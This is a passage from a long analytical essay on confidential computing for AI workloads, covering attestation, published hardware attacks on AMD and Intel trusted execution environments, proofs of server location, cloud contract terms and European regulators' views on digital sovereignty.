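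*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Google and Apple engineered an open-source host stack for this service. Google can evidently open its software when a customer as large as Apple requires it. The announcement says the work will benefit all of Google's customers, but it doesn't offer them the open stack. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish the detailed security guide later in the year, so outsiders have had little time to test Apple's claims.

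Meta has let outsiders examine its system more closely. Its *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets two requirements beyond hiding memory. An attacker shouldn't be able to target one user without attacking the whole system, and the servers must lose access to messages once a session ends. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on the system, the network company Fastly relays users' requests to Meta, while Cloudflare maintains the log. The log includes hashes of the instructions given to the language model, since changed instructions could make an approved model behave differently.

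Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a twelve-week review, eight of them high-severity. One was that the attestation didn't guarantee fresh evidence. Two medium-severity findings concerned key changes that could identify users. If a server gives one person an encryption key that nobody else has, every request encrypted with it can be traced to that person, even if the relay hides their address.

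heise online's *Writing Help* reports further findings from both audits. The evidence wasn't tied to Meta's own processors, which left the service open to diversion attacks through any compromised AMD chip. At first, the system didn't check the NVIDIA GPUs at all. NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces in the protected VMs, through which a compromised host could have extracted data.

Trail of Bits also found a way to inject code through environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts. If the measurement doesn't cover these settings, the host can change what an approved program does without changing its hash. The first lesson in Trail of Bits' later article, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), is never to trust data outside the measurement.

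Meta fixed most of the critical flaws before launch, according to heise online, though the attested TLS flaw remained. According to both audits, the system's security still depends on trust, including trust that Meta isn't colluding with others. The relay and the log protect users only while Fastly and Cloudflare act independently of Meta.

Google's system relied more on an auditor's findings at launch. In its *Private AI Compute technical brief*, Google calls an outside review of the design "a foundational step" and promises more ways for outsiders to verify the system themselves. The brief also links to instructions for a published ledger.

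The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group, again the auditor, found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses. Under certain conditions, the leak could reveal who sent a request, but Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group (2025) notes limits to its coverage of several components, including the attestation between the front-end services and the servers that run the model, but considers the overall coverage reasonable.

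### Can users verify a service they don't run?

ANSSI argues that cloud providers keep full control of "confidential services", such as databases they run in protected hardware for many customers at once, and that it is "never possible for the user to meaningfully attest" one. It advises customers to treat these services with the same caution as the ordinary versions.

If the provider publishes neither the code nor a log, a customer who receives a valid hash can compare it only with the provider's own value. A shared service also holds other customers' data, so the provider can't let each customer install or approve its own version of the software.

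Apple's and Meta's systems are harder to dismiss. Their users can't choose the software either, but a phone can refuse a server whose software isn't on the public record. Researchers who have no contract with the operator can examine that record on everyone's behalf. Almost no user will do this personally, but it is still a meaningful check, so "never" is too strong.

The operator of a confidential service still has a lot of control. Meta writes the WhatsApp app that checks Meta's servers, and Apple writes the operating system that checks Apple's. An operator that wanted to cheat could change the checking program instead of the server, although researchers who study the program might discover the change. A proper examination also takes a lot of work. The audit of Meta's system took twelve weeks, and a review of that length doesn't accompany every update, even though every update is logged.

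A hospital that sends patient records to a confidential service could write its own client, accept only particular software hashes, and reject each new version until someone the hospital trusts has examined it. But a service with thousands of customers is unlikely to keep an old version running for one of them. The hospital would have to approve the update on the provider's schedule or stop using the service.

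## Attacks on protected hardware and recovery from them

The hospital's checks depend on the processor keeping the VM's memory private and its own signing key secret. Researchers have defeated both protections several times on AMD and Intel processors. Some attacks require only control of the host's software, while others require a few minutes of physical access to the machine or recording equipment that stays attached to it. Few outsiders could get that access, but a cloud provider has all of it on every server it owns.

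### Attacks through the host's software

AMD's server chips contain a small security processor that runs AMD's firmware. It sets up the table that records which VM owns each page of memory and produces the signed attestation reports. Three attacks published in 2026, called Fabricked, Staleus and BreakFAST, disrupt the security processor's access to memory.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server. AMD treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should withstand this attacker. In the paper's tests, however, the page-ownership table failed to protect the VM, and the host could read and change the VM's memory. The host could also forge attestation reports, or run the VM in debug mode without SEV-SNP's checks detecting it.

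The severity scores below are out of 10. They come from Sardar's comparison and, for a fourth attack called StackWarp, from The Hacker News (2026):

| Attack | What the host must control | What fails | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Privacy and integrity of VM memory; attestation | 5.9 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Privacy and integrity of VM memory | 4.0 |
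| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | The security processor's access to memory | 4.2 and 5.9, for two flaws |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Integrity of programs running in the VM | 4.6 |

These scores seem low for attacks that defeat the technology's main purpose. One reason is that the attacks need administrator rights, which a cloud provider always has. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also rates Fabricked as having no effect on confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues report that the host can read the VM's memory. Customers should give more weight to what a flaw lets the provider do than to its score.

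AMD's and the researchers' descriptions of Staleus also differ. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* warns of lost updates and corrupted data, and says an attacker needs precise timing. The researchers' summary, *Staleus* (2026), reports that an attacker can read and write without restriction inside a fully attested VM. The need for precise timing probably wouldn't hinder a provider much, because it can practise on its own identical servers.

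StackWarp affects all five generations of AMD's Zen processors and lets the host run its own code inside a confidential VM. The attack can recover an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature. Because the interference starts after launch, the VM's launch measurements would still be correct.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two more attacks, which became public in November. Mior requires the same control as Fabricked and has similar effects. According to *Mior* (2026), the host can read and change VM memory and forge attestation reports that pass as valid. Skyfall requires only control of the hypervisor, and leaks data that a VM leaves in the processor's cache. *SKYFALL* explains that the attack relies partly on gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws.

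The long list of attacks on AMD is weak evidence that Intel's TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's equivalent safeguard, but found that it was proprietary and undocumented. A tool called TDXRay can trace which parts of memory a TDX VM uses, which is a side channel (a leak of information through a program's behaviour). AMD's response, *TDXRay*, says that the paper reveals no new flaw in AMD's products, because SEV-SNP's threat model already excludes such side channels. Vendors' exclusions therefore cover some software attacks as well as physical ones.

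Side channels can also expose AI models. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but someone who taps the memory can still read the ciphertext.

### Attacks that require access to the machine

Intel's and AMD's memory encryption has two known weaknesses. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The encryption also lacks freshness, meaning the processor can't detect when memory returns an older copy of the ciphertext instead of the latest one.

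A tree of hashes over all protected memory, with its root inside the processor, can guarantee freshness. If each node covers eight items, a tree over 128 megabytes of 64-byte blocks has seven levels, and a tree over 1.5 terabytes has twelve. Checking those levels slows memory access. ANSSI notes that Intel dropped memory integrity from later versions of SGX, its older technology for protecting individual programs, in favour of performance and more flexible memory.

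Most of the attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. BadRAM uses an altered memory module instead:

| Attack | Memory | Technology affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4, DDR5 | SEV-SNP | About $10 | Altered VM memory and false attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
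| DDRop | DDR5 | TDX, SGX, SEV-SNP | Under $200 | The processor accepts old data as current |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | About $1,000 | Stolen attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | TDX, SGX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation keys and other secrets |

The first three attacks need only brief access to the machine. Once someone has installed the part, perhaps during maintenance, the rest of the attack runs from the host's software. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for that attack and says it leaves no trace.

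AMD responded to BadRAM with a firmware check at start-up, but Battering RAM becomes active after such checks have finished (Keysight, 2025). The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a newer attack that exploits the lack of freshness protection on DDR5 memory, which current servers use.

WireTap and TEE.fail need longer access because the equipment has to record memory traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker needs the machine only until they have extracted an attestation key. TEE.fail, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), took some of its keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status".

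TEE.fail also used stolen processor keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode. GPU workloads ran outside any TEE, and attestation still passed. The attack required no key from the GPU, because a forged processor report can make an ordinary VM look confidential even when the GPU's own report is genuine. This is probably easier than attacking the memory inside the GPU's package.

These attacks used Intel and AMD processors. They don't show whether NVIDIA's Vera, the processor in the Vera Rubin rack, would resist similar methods.

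### What a thief can do with an attestation key

If a thief steals the key to one of the hospital's disks, the hospital can re-encrypt the disk with a new key. A stolen attestation key is worse because the thief can use it to forge attestations for machines that do not exist.

Suppose the hospital's key broker sends a nonce to the thief's ordinary computer, which is impersonating a confidential VM. The computer writes a report with that nonce, the approved software hashes, the latest firmware version and debug mode marked as off. It signs the report with the stolen key, and the certificate chain leads back to the manufacturer. Every check passes, so the broker sends the decryption key for the model's weights to an unprotected computer.

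The thief can use the same attestation key against any customer whose verifier accepts every genuine processor. A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only chips on an approved list and raising an alarm if one chip seems to be running in two places. But these measures don't reliably protect the hospital from its own provider, which could take the key from an approved chip and then switch off the real server.

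### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It gives the same answer to researchers from KU Leuven and other universities in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel doesn't plan to fix TEE.fail either, according to SC Media.

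This position has a practical basis, because the weakness is in the design of the memory encryption and a firmware update is unlikely to add freshness to processors already in use. But in a rented data centre, the excluded attacker could be the provider itself.

Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* argues that a cloud TEE can support narrow claims, such as that a signing service ran a particular image, but can't guarantee that the operator is unable to see the customer's data. It cites an old rule from Microsoft's list of security laws: if a bad actor has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it isn't your computer anymore.

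This is right about a determined provider, but a provider's employees don't all have the same access. An administrator who works remotely may control thousands of hypervisors without ever entering a data centre. A TEE still makes it harder for that person to read the hospital's records if the firmware is up to date.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is hardest to defend when the machine's owner is anonymous. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that rents out machines belonging to anonymous, unverified owners. The network relies on TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode to protect customers from those owners, and each VM repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. But an owner has unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the machine, and a stolen attestation key could satisfy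 the repeated checks as well as the first. Two of the paper's six authors work for Intel, whose own threat model excludes physical attacks.

Defenders of confidential computing can reply that physical attacks are expensive, detectable and hard to repeat at scale. Expense is a weaker argument now that the equipment costs between $10 and $1,000. The need for skilled staff and the risk of being caught are stronger deterrents, particularly for a large provider with a reputation to lose.

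Detection depends mostly on the provider. Cameras, door records and maintenance logs can expose a rogue technician, but the provider controls all of them. A customer might notice if a server went offline while someone installed an interposer, but a provider could install it before renting out the server.

The argument about scale is better, because the hospital's training job uses sixteen servers and an attacker who wanted all the data in memory would have to tamper with each one. However, a server that runs the finished model may hold all its weights, so tampering with that one machine could be enough to steal them. One stolen attestation key may also be enough to let many fake machines pass attestation.

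### Updating, revoking and attesting again

Firmware updates can fix many of the software flaws. AMD sends the update to server makers, who adapt it for their motherboards, and the provider then installs it. After that, the processor's evidence shows a higher version number, which the hospital can set as its new minimum.

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December, but didn't publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026. The delay gave providers about four months to install the update before AMD publicised the flaw. Customers who waited for the bulletin before raising the minimum version they accepted would have continued to accept vulnerable machines until April.

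The new minimum depends on the processor. For Fabricked, AMD requires SEV-SNP firmware version 5 on its EPYC 9005 series, version 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series, and version 29 on the 7003 series, where the verifier also has to check a separate bit in the evidence. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* adds minimum microcode versions for StackWarp, and these differ even between two variants of the 9005 series.

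Customers may have to wait longer for the newest fixes. The Hacker News reports that AMD's firmware fix for Mior and microcode fix for Skyfall both date from 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to send server makers the full platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

A verifier can normally trust the version number because AMD's processors derive their signing key from a secret seed in the chip and the firmware version. A server with old firmware signs with the old version's key, so it can't pass as updated. Raising the minimum firmware version should therefore exclude servers still vulnerable to Fabricked, even if they sign false reports.

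This safeguard fails if someone steals the seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, AMD's 7003 series. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the signing key for any firmware version and report a patch that the server doesn't have. The attacker still has the seed even if an update closes the flaw that exposed it.

Shen and Qin describe their attack as software-only. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD thanks Shen for reporting a way to run code on the security processor but says the attack requires physical access. It is unclear whether the two documents describe the same flaw. AMD considered the reported attack out of scope but released fixes anyway, so customers can receive updates even for attacks that the threat model excludes.

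If a chip's seed or key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate so that verifiers reject everything the chip signs. But someone has to discover which chip is affected, and a thief has no reason to reveal it. Revoking a whole generation of processors would be safer, but would lock out every honest customer who uses them. Even then, an attacker with an interposer could steal a key from a newer chip with the same weakness.

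Vulnerable machines can also keep their access after a fix becomes available. Suppose the provider takes 14 days to update its servers, and the hospital waits until then to raise the minimum version it accepts so that its model stays online. If certificates last one hour and connections can stay open for another 30 minutes, a server that missed the update could keep its access for 14 days and 90 minutes. Shorter-lived certificates would reduce that time by only minutes. Raising the minimum immediately could reduce it by days, but the hospital's doctors might lose the model until the provider updated its servers.

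Once the servers have passed attestation again, the hospital should replace any keys that the flaw could have exposed and re-encrypt the weights. This protects future copies of the model but can't recover weights or patient records already stolen.

### Proving where a machine is

Since vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, customers need to know that their server is in a guarded building. Ordinary attestation evidence can identify the chip and its software, but it doesn't show where the machine is.

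A proposal called data-centre execution assurance would link the confidential VM's evidence to a TPM on the same server. The provider vouches for the TPMs in its data centres, and the verifier checks that both sets of evidence come from the same machine. This could stop an outsider with a stolen processor key from posing as a server in a large provider's data centre. It wouldn't protect the hospital from the provider, which vouches for the TPM and controls the building.

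The network that Patidar and colleagues describe uses a simpler check, in which the key broker accepts requests for a VM only from the same internet address after the VM first passes attestation. This makes it harder to move the encrypted disk elsewhere, but an address identifies a network connection rather than a building, so an owner could put another computer behind the same connection. If the address changes for an innocent reason, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible.

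Network timing provides evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's word. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The time a message takes to reach a server and return therefore limits how far away the server can be:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the server is at most 79 kilometres away. Measurements from several known places each give a circle, and the server must be where all the circles overlap.

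Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this method on rented GPUs. For a B200, 169 measurement points around the world responded. After they discarded one physically impossible result, the rest placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The result depends on having measurement points nearby. In another test, with 30 points, the smallest circle of possible locations had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and a server supposedly in Sofia could also have been in Reykjavik.

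A host's replies can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that something is nearby. A slow reply doesn't show that the server is far away, because the host can delay its replies. The host could also place a small computer near the measurement points to answer for a GPU in another country.

Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by adding a fingerprint of the GPU, based on tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory. They argue that a stand-in computer couldn't reproduce it. But in the B200 test, they timed ordinary network replies from an open port, and a stand-in could send those while the distant GPU supplied the fingerprint. They also compared fingerprints from two different GPU models, so they rely on earlier research to show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

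Even a sound timing result couldn't show who can enter the building or whether someone has fitted an interposer. The area within 44 kilometres of a data centre can contain many other buildings. Timing is more useful for checking a contractual promise to keep data in a particular country, if the whole area lies inside that country.

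## Contract terms compared with what attestation can show

Cloud contracts contain many promises, including promises about which country the data stays in, who may read it, when the provider deletes it, and what the provider pays if it breaks its word. Customers may be able to verify only some of these promises cryptographically, although VentureBeat wrote that they can verify cloud systems this way instead of relying on contractual trust.

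A cloud contract usually has several parts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says its general agreement takes effect when a customer clicks "I Accept" or starts using a service. Service terms add rules for particular products, and service level agreements set availability targets. A data-processing addendum governs personal data. Large customers can negotiate changes, but most accept the standard text.

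### Ten promises and their evidence

The promises in this table are common in such contracts:

| Promise | Can attestation show it? | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator access: staff won't read the customer's data | Mostly, inside a confidential VM | A signed report that memory protection is on and debugging is off | Physical attacks, hardware flaws, and data in the provider's other services |
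| Software integrity: the provider runs secure, unaltered systems | Partly | Measurements that match reference values | Closed firmware, and flaws in approved software |
| Location: data stays in the chosen region | Barely | The chip's identity, or network timing | The provider's word about the building and the backups |
| Deletion: the provider erases data when the contract ends | No | None, but the customer can destroy its own key | Unencrypted logs and copies |
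| Availability: the service meets its target | No | None | Service credits, and the customer's own spare capacity |
| Incident notice: the provider reports breaches promptly | No | A failed check may reveal a few incidents | The provider's ability to detect a breach and its willingness to report it |
| Legal demands: the provider challenges them and warns the customer if it may | No | None, although encryption limits what the provider can hand over | Secret orders, account records and traffic data |
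| Subcontractors: the provider names them and holds them to the same rules | No | Certificates name the chip maker, not the company that maintains the server | The provider's list, and the right to object |
| Audit rights: the customer or an auditor may check the provider's controls | Partly | Signed evidence from every machine | Staff vetting, training and building security |
| Liability: the provider pays for certain losses | No | Signed evidence may help to prove a claim | Caps and exclusions |

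Attestation helps most with operator access and software integrity. Even there, Eisoldt and colleagues found that large providers keep control of critical software in confidential VMs. ANSSI adds that customers usually combine virtual machines they control with the provider's databases, identity systems and monitoring tools. Once those services process the data, the customer has to trust the provider's whole environment, and most of the benefit of confidential computing disappears.

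Attestation can't prove deletion, because a signed report describes one machine and doesn't cover copies elsewhere. But if the hospital's weights leave the confidential VM only in encrypted form, the hospital can get most of the benefit of deletion by destroying every copy of the key, which makes any files the provider keeps unreadable. This fails if a program has written the data unencrypted to a log or a disk.

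Contract terms on deletion can also be vague. Sinnet, the Chinese company that operates AWS's Beijing region, promises that after an account closes, it will delete the customer's content "in accordance with the technical documentation". The customer has to read that documentation to learn how long deletion takes and whether backups are deleted too.

Attestation can reduce availability. ANSSI warns that if the customer keeps its keys outside the cloud, a failure of the cloud, the key service or the link between them can stop the whole system. If the cloud and the hospital's key broker each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are working about 99.8% of the time. The time when a server can't start and get its key then doubles, from about 43 to 86 minutes in a 30-day month. The provider's service level agreement covers only the provider's share of that downtime.

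Some promises restrict what the provider does with data it legitimately has. Sinnet also promises not to use a customer's content or usage data to compete with that customer. This matters to an AI company whose cloud provider sells its own models. A confidential VM helps enforce the promise for content such as model weights, because it keeps the provider from reading them. But the provider still knows how many GPUs the company rents and when they are busy, and only the contract restricts how it uses that information.

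### How contracts fail

AWS's standard agreement has for years capped each side's total liability at what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits and the value of the customer's content. If the hospital pays €30,000 a month for the service, the cap is €360,000. After a breach that exposed 200,000 patients' records, it could recover at most €1.80 per patient. Large customers sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches.

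The customer also has to discover the breach and prove it. Most customers rely on reports by auditors, who examine a sample of records from a period that has already ended. If administrators opened 10,000 sessions in a year, five of them improper, and an auditor checked 25 at random, there would be about a 98.8% chance that the sample contained none of the five.

Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* makes a similar criticism of the companies that issue website certificates, which publish a written policy and have auditors sample evidence of whether they followed it. The article proposes that an attested program enforce the policy, instead of the company promising to follow it, and attach the policy's hash to the program's evidence. This has an advantage over an audit because a key broker checks every server before releasing a key, rather than 25 servers after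 the fact. However, it works only for policies that a program can enforce.

A cloud provider's practice can differ greatly from what a customer thinks it has approved. The US Defense Department requires that people who handle its sensitive data be US citizens or permanent residents. In 2025, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain the department's cloud systems. US workers with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervised the engineers, but many escorts lacked the expertise to judge the engineers' work.

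Microsoft mentioned the escorts about two-thirds of the way through its 125-page security plan of 28 February 2025. It wrote that screened operators would accompany "non-screened personnel", but didn't mention that some of those people worked in foreign countries or that a staffing company could employ the escorts. The department's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the arrangement.

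An outside assessor, Kratos, had also reviewed Microsoft's controls. The US government requires such assessments but lets the cloud provider choose and pay the assessor. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos rejected this and pointed to its accreditation by an independent industry group. It didn't answer ProPublica's question about whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could include foreign workers.

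The arrangement lasted about a decade. According to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it "was designed to comply with contracting rules" but exposed the department to unacceptable risk. The department sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered a new audit and began investigating whether the engineers had compromised its systems. ProPublica documented the risk and the omissions but reported no confirmed theft of data.

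Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. Its contract had not ruled out the practice, so the department later made its terms more specific. The new terms banned cloud vendors from using China-based staff on the department's systems and required them to keep digital records of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported.

Attestation could have reduced the damage a badly supervised engineer might do. If the department had kept its own keys and run its programs in confidential VMs, an engineer working on the host would have had to break the processor's isolation to read the programs' memory. But attestation wouldn't have revealed where the engineers lived or who employed the escorts. It also wouldn't have protected data in Microsoft's own services, such as email, which Microsoft's software has to process unencrypted.

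### Why AWS promises something it calls impossible

AWS combines a technical restriction with a contractual promise. It designed Nitro, the hardware and hypervisor behind its virtual machines, so that staff can't log in to the host. According to AWS, even its most privileged operators can maintain a server only through a limited set of logged and audited commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

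AWS (2026) makes this design a commitment in its Service Terms. As quoted in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, the terms state that AWS staff have no access to customers' content on Nitro virtual machines and "no technical means or APIs available" to get it. AWS says it added the term because these controls are so fundamental to Nitro. In conference slides, AWS (2026) describes the commitment as "Legally binding, not just technical documentation".

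A promise is useful here because customers can't check the restriction themselves. AWS designs the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud, so relying on evidence signed by Nitro still requires customers to trust AWS. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system in 2023 and supported AWS's claims. NCC Group says its review covered the management commands, how AWS develops and deploys them, and which employees may use them. But it did not evaluate the Nitro hypervisor and firmware, which could also contain a hidden means of access.

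The promise also gives customers a legal claim. A product description can become out of date when the design changes, but if AWS built a way for staff to read memory while the term was in force, it would be in breach. However, AWS can revise its terms, and a customer who proved a breach could recover damages only up to the liability cap.

The technical restriction makes the promise easier to believe. A company that only forbids its staff to read memory depends on thousands of people obeying. If no command for reading memory exists, a dishonest employee would first have to create one, which should involve more people and leave more traces. AWS's 2026 slides also mention a mathematical proof that its newer isolation software is correct. Such a proof would be stronger than a review of procedures, but customers would still need evidence that their server was running the software AWS had proved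 correct.

### What the law requires whatever the technology

Attestation couldn't replace a European hospital's contract with its cloud provider, even if the hardware were perfect. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation that controls personal data to have a binding contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf.

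Under that contract, the provider may process the data only on the customer's documented instructions. It must bind its staff to confidentiality, secure the data, help the customer respond to breaches, and delete or return the data when the contract ends. It needs the customer's authorisation to use subcontractors, must hold them to the same duties, and is liable for their failures. It must also allow audits and inspections.

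Attestation can help with some of these duties. Article 28 requires customers to choose only providers that offer sufficient guarantees, and evidence of memory protection could support that choice. AWS's GDPR compliance guide, *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, cites Nitro's lack of operator access for this purpose. The GDPR also gives people harmed by a violation a right to compensation, and a liability cap agreed between the hospital and its provider doesn't bind the patients.

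The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Their contracts with technology providers must specify the countries where the provider will store and process data, and require advance notice of changes. The provider must also help during incidents and return the data if it becomes insolvent.

For critical or important functions, DORA also requires unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the firm and its supervisors, along with an exit plan that gives the firm time to move elsewhere. The firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. A bank could show its supervisor attestation results as evidence of confidentiality and integrity, but those results wouldn't give the supervisor the right to inspect the provider's premises.

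Transfers of personal data outside the EU raise a harder problem. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed them in its 2021 recommendations. It could not envisage an effective technical measure for cases where a cloud provider needs unencrypted data and the destination country's authorities can in practice demand more data than is necessary and proportionate. Encrypting data in transit and in storage isn't enough if the provider has the keys.

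Vendors of confidential computing can reply that, with their technology, the processor needs unencrypted data but the provider doesn't, and the customer can keep the keys. This argument is reasonable for a confidential VM whose every layer the customer has verified, but much weaker if the provider's own closed software runs inside the VM. The recommendations don't settle the matter, so a customer who relies on this argument takes a legal risk. While the EU's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States stands, transfers to US companies certified under it don't need such extra measures.

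### Demands from foreign governments

A contract can't override a law that binds the provider. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, he conceded that he couldn't. ActuIA, a French news site about AI, quotes the company's answer as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

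Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, gave a fuller defence at another sworn hearing in May 2026, officially recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). She said that a demand for content under the CLOUD Act requires a judge and probable cause to expect evidence of a specific serious crime. She also said that Microsoft challenges demands that are vague, excessive or in conflict with another country's law, doesn't hand over customers' encryption keys, and has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities.

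Both statements can be true, since Microsoft may never have handed over such data and still be unable to promise that it never will. De Bilbao also said that Microsoft's European contracts commit it to obey EU law in all cases. That commitment doesn't release Microsoft from a valid US order. Her description of judicial safeguards applies to the CLOUD Act, but a French Sénat report also lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and an executive order on intelligence gathering as ways for US authorities to obtain data from cloud companies.

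A European provider may protect a customer from foreign courts, but not from its own. De Bilbao pointed out that a 2023 EU regulation allows an authority in one member state to order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever the data is stored.

The technology can limit what a provider is able to disclose under an order, which a contract can't do. If the hospital alone controls the key broker and its data is unencrypted only inside a verified confidential VM, the provider can supply encrypted files, account details and traffic records, but it doesn't have the patient records in readable form.

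An authority might then try to order the provider to alter the VM's firmware or attach recording equipment to the server. Whether it could do so lawfully would depend on the country and the statute. Attestation could reveal the altered firmware if the hospital had an independent reference value for it, but it wouldn't detect the recording equipment.

### The agencies' verdicts and the vendors' reply

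ANSSI's October 2025 paper tells customers not to rely on confidential computing against a potentially hostile provider. ANSSI also rejects the claim, which it says commercial providers often make, that the technology lets customers run programs remotely as securely as on their own premises.

ANSSI also gives reasons other than hardware attacks. A program inside a confidential VM needs special hardening because ordinary operating systems trust the hardware they run on, but the host of a confidential VM can send it false device data or interrupts at chosen moments. No profile yet exists for certifying secure remote execution under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluation.

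The paper also finds the technology insufficient for section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, ANSSI's qualification for cloud services that handle sensitive data. That section is meant to protect customers from non-European law. According to Hellwig, Hattwig and Schulz (2026) in *Digital Sovereignty*, it limits any single non-EU shareholder to 24% of the provider and all non-EU shareholders together to 39%. A processor's signature can't show who owns a company, so the technology would be insufficient even if the hardware had no flaws.

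France has dealt with the problem of foreign law by changing who operates the cloud. Google's French public affairs director for cloud told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that SecNumCloud excludes Google because its nationality and capital are American. Google instead supplies technology to S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, and has only an observer's seat there, with no vote or veto. S3NS obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025.

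Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) takes a similar view. In July 2026, its deputy press spokesperson, Carina Hilt, told the technology news site The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty", as Sardar records. She added that it doesn't remove dependence on other services, such as identity and key management. This was a short press comment, not a technical study like ANSSI's, and the word "alone" leaves room for confidential computing as one measure among several.

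In April 2026, the BSI published its own framework for judging how much control customers have over cloud services, according to KPMG. Ownership is disputed there too. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports that CISPE, an association of European cloud companies, says the criteria don't protect customers from US law. CISPE's members compete with US providers, so they have a commercial interest in stricter rules.

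European-owned clouds still run on foreign processors. Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* points out that SecNumCloud has nearly 1,200 requirements but doesn't certify the processor. It argues that a 2024 amendment to FISA also applies to chip makers such as Intel and AMD. This is disputable because the amendment covers service providers with access to communications equipment, and a company that has sold a chip may no longer have that access.

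In *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, Sardar (2026) raises the same concern about dependence on chip makers outside Europe, and adds that a relay attack could redirect a customer's connection anywhere in the world. He asks who is sovereign in confidential computing today and answers, "Attackers are!" That overstates the case, because the relay attack requires a leaked private key and several of the hardware attacks require physical access.

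The vendors' best reply is that the agencies are judging the technology against the wrong alternative. Most customers won't build a guarded data centre, so they must choose between a cloud with memory protection and the same cloud without it. An ordinary contract offers compensation after a breach but leaves thousands of administrators technically able to read a customer's memory, whereas attestation withholds the key from them beforehand. SecNumCloud's ownership limits also don't stop a dishonest administrator at a French-owned provider from reading memory.

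ANSSI accepts much of this and calls confidential VMs a net benefit in most cases. The reply is convincing when the threat is a rogue employee or an intruder who takes over the host, but not when it is a hostile provider, which controls the building. It also doesn't justify dropping the contract.

### A developer's model weights on a rented server

Suppose a small AI company has spent $50 million training a model and rents GPU servers for $400,000 a month to offer it to customers. The company encrypts the weights before uploading them, and a key broker in its own office releases the decryption key only to servers that pass attestation.

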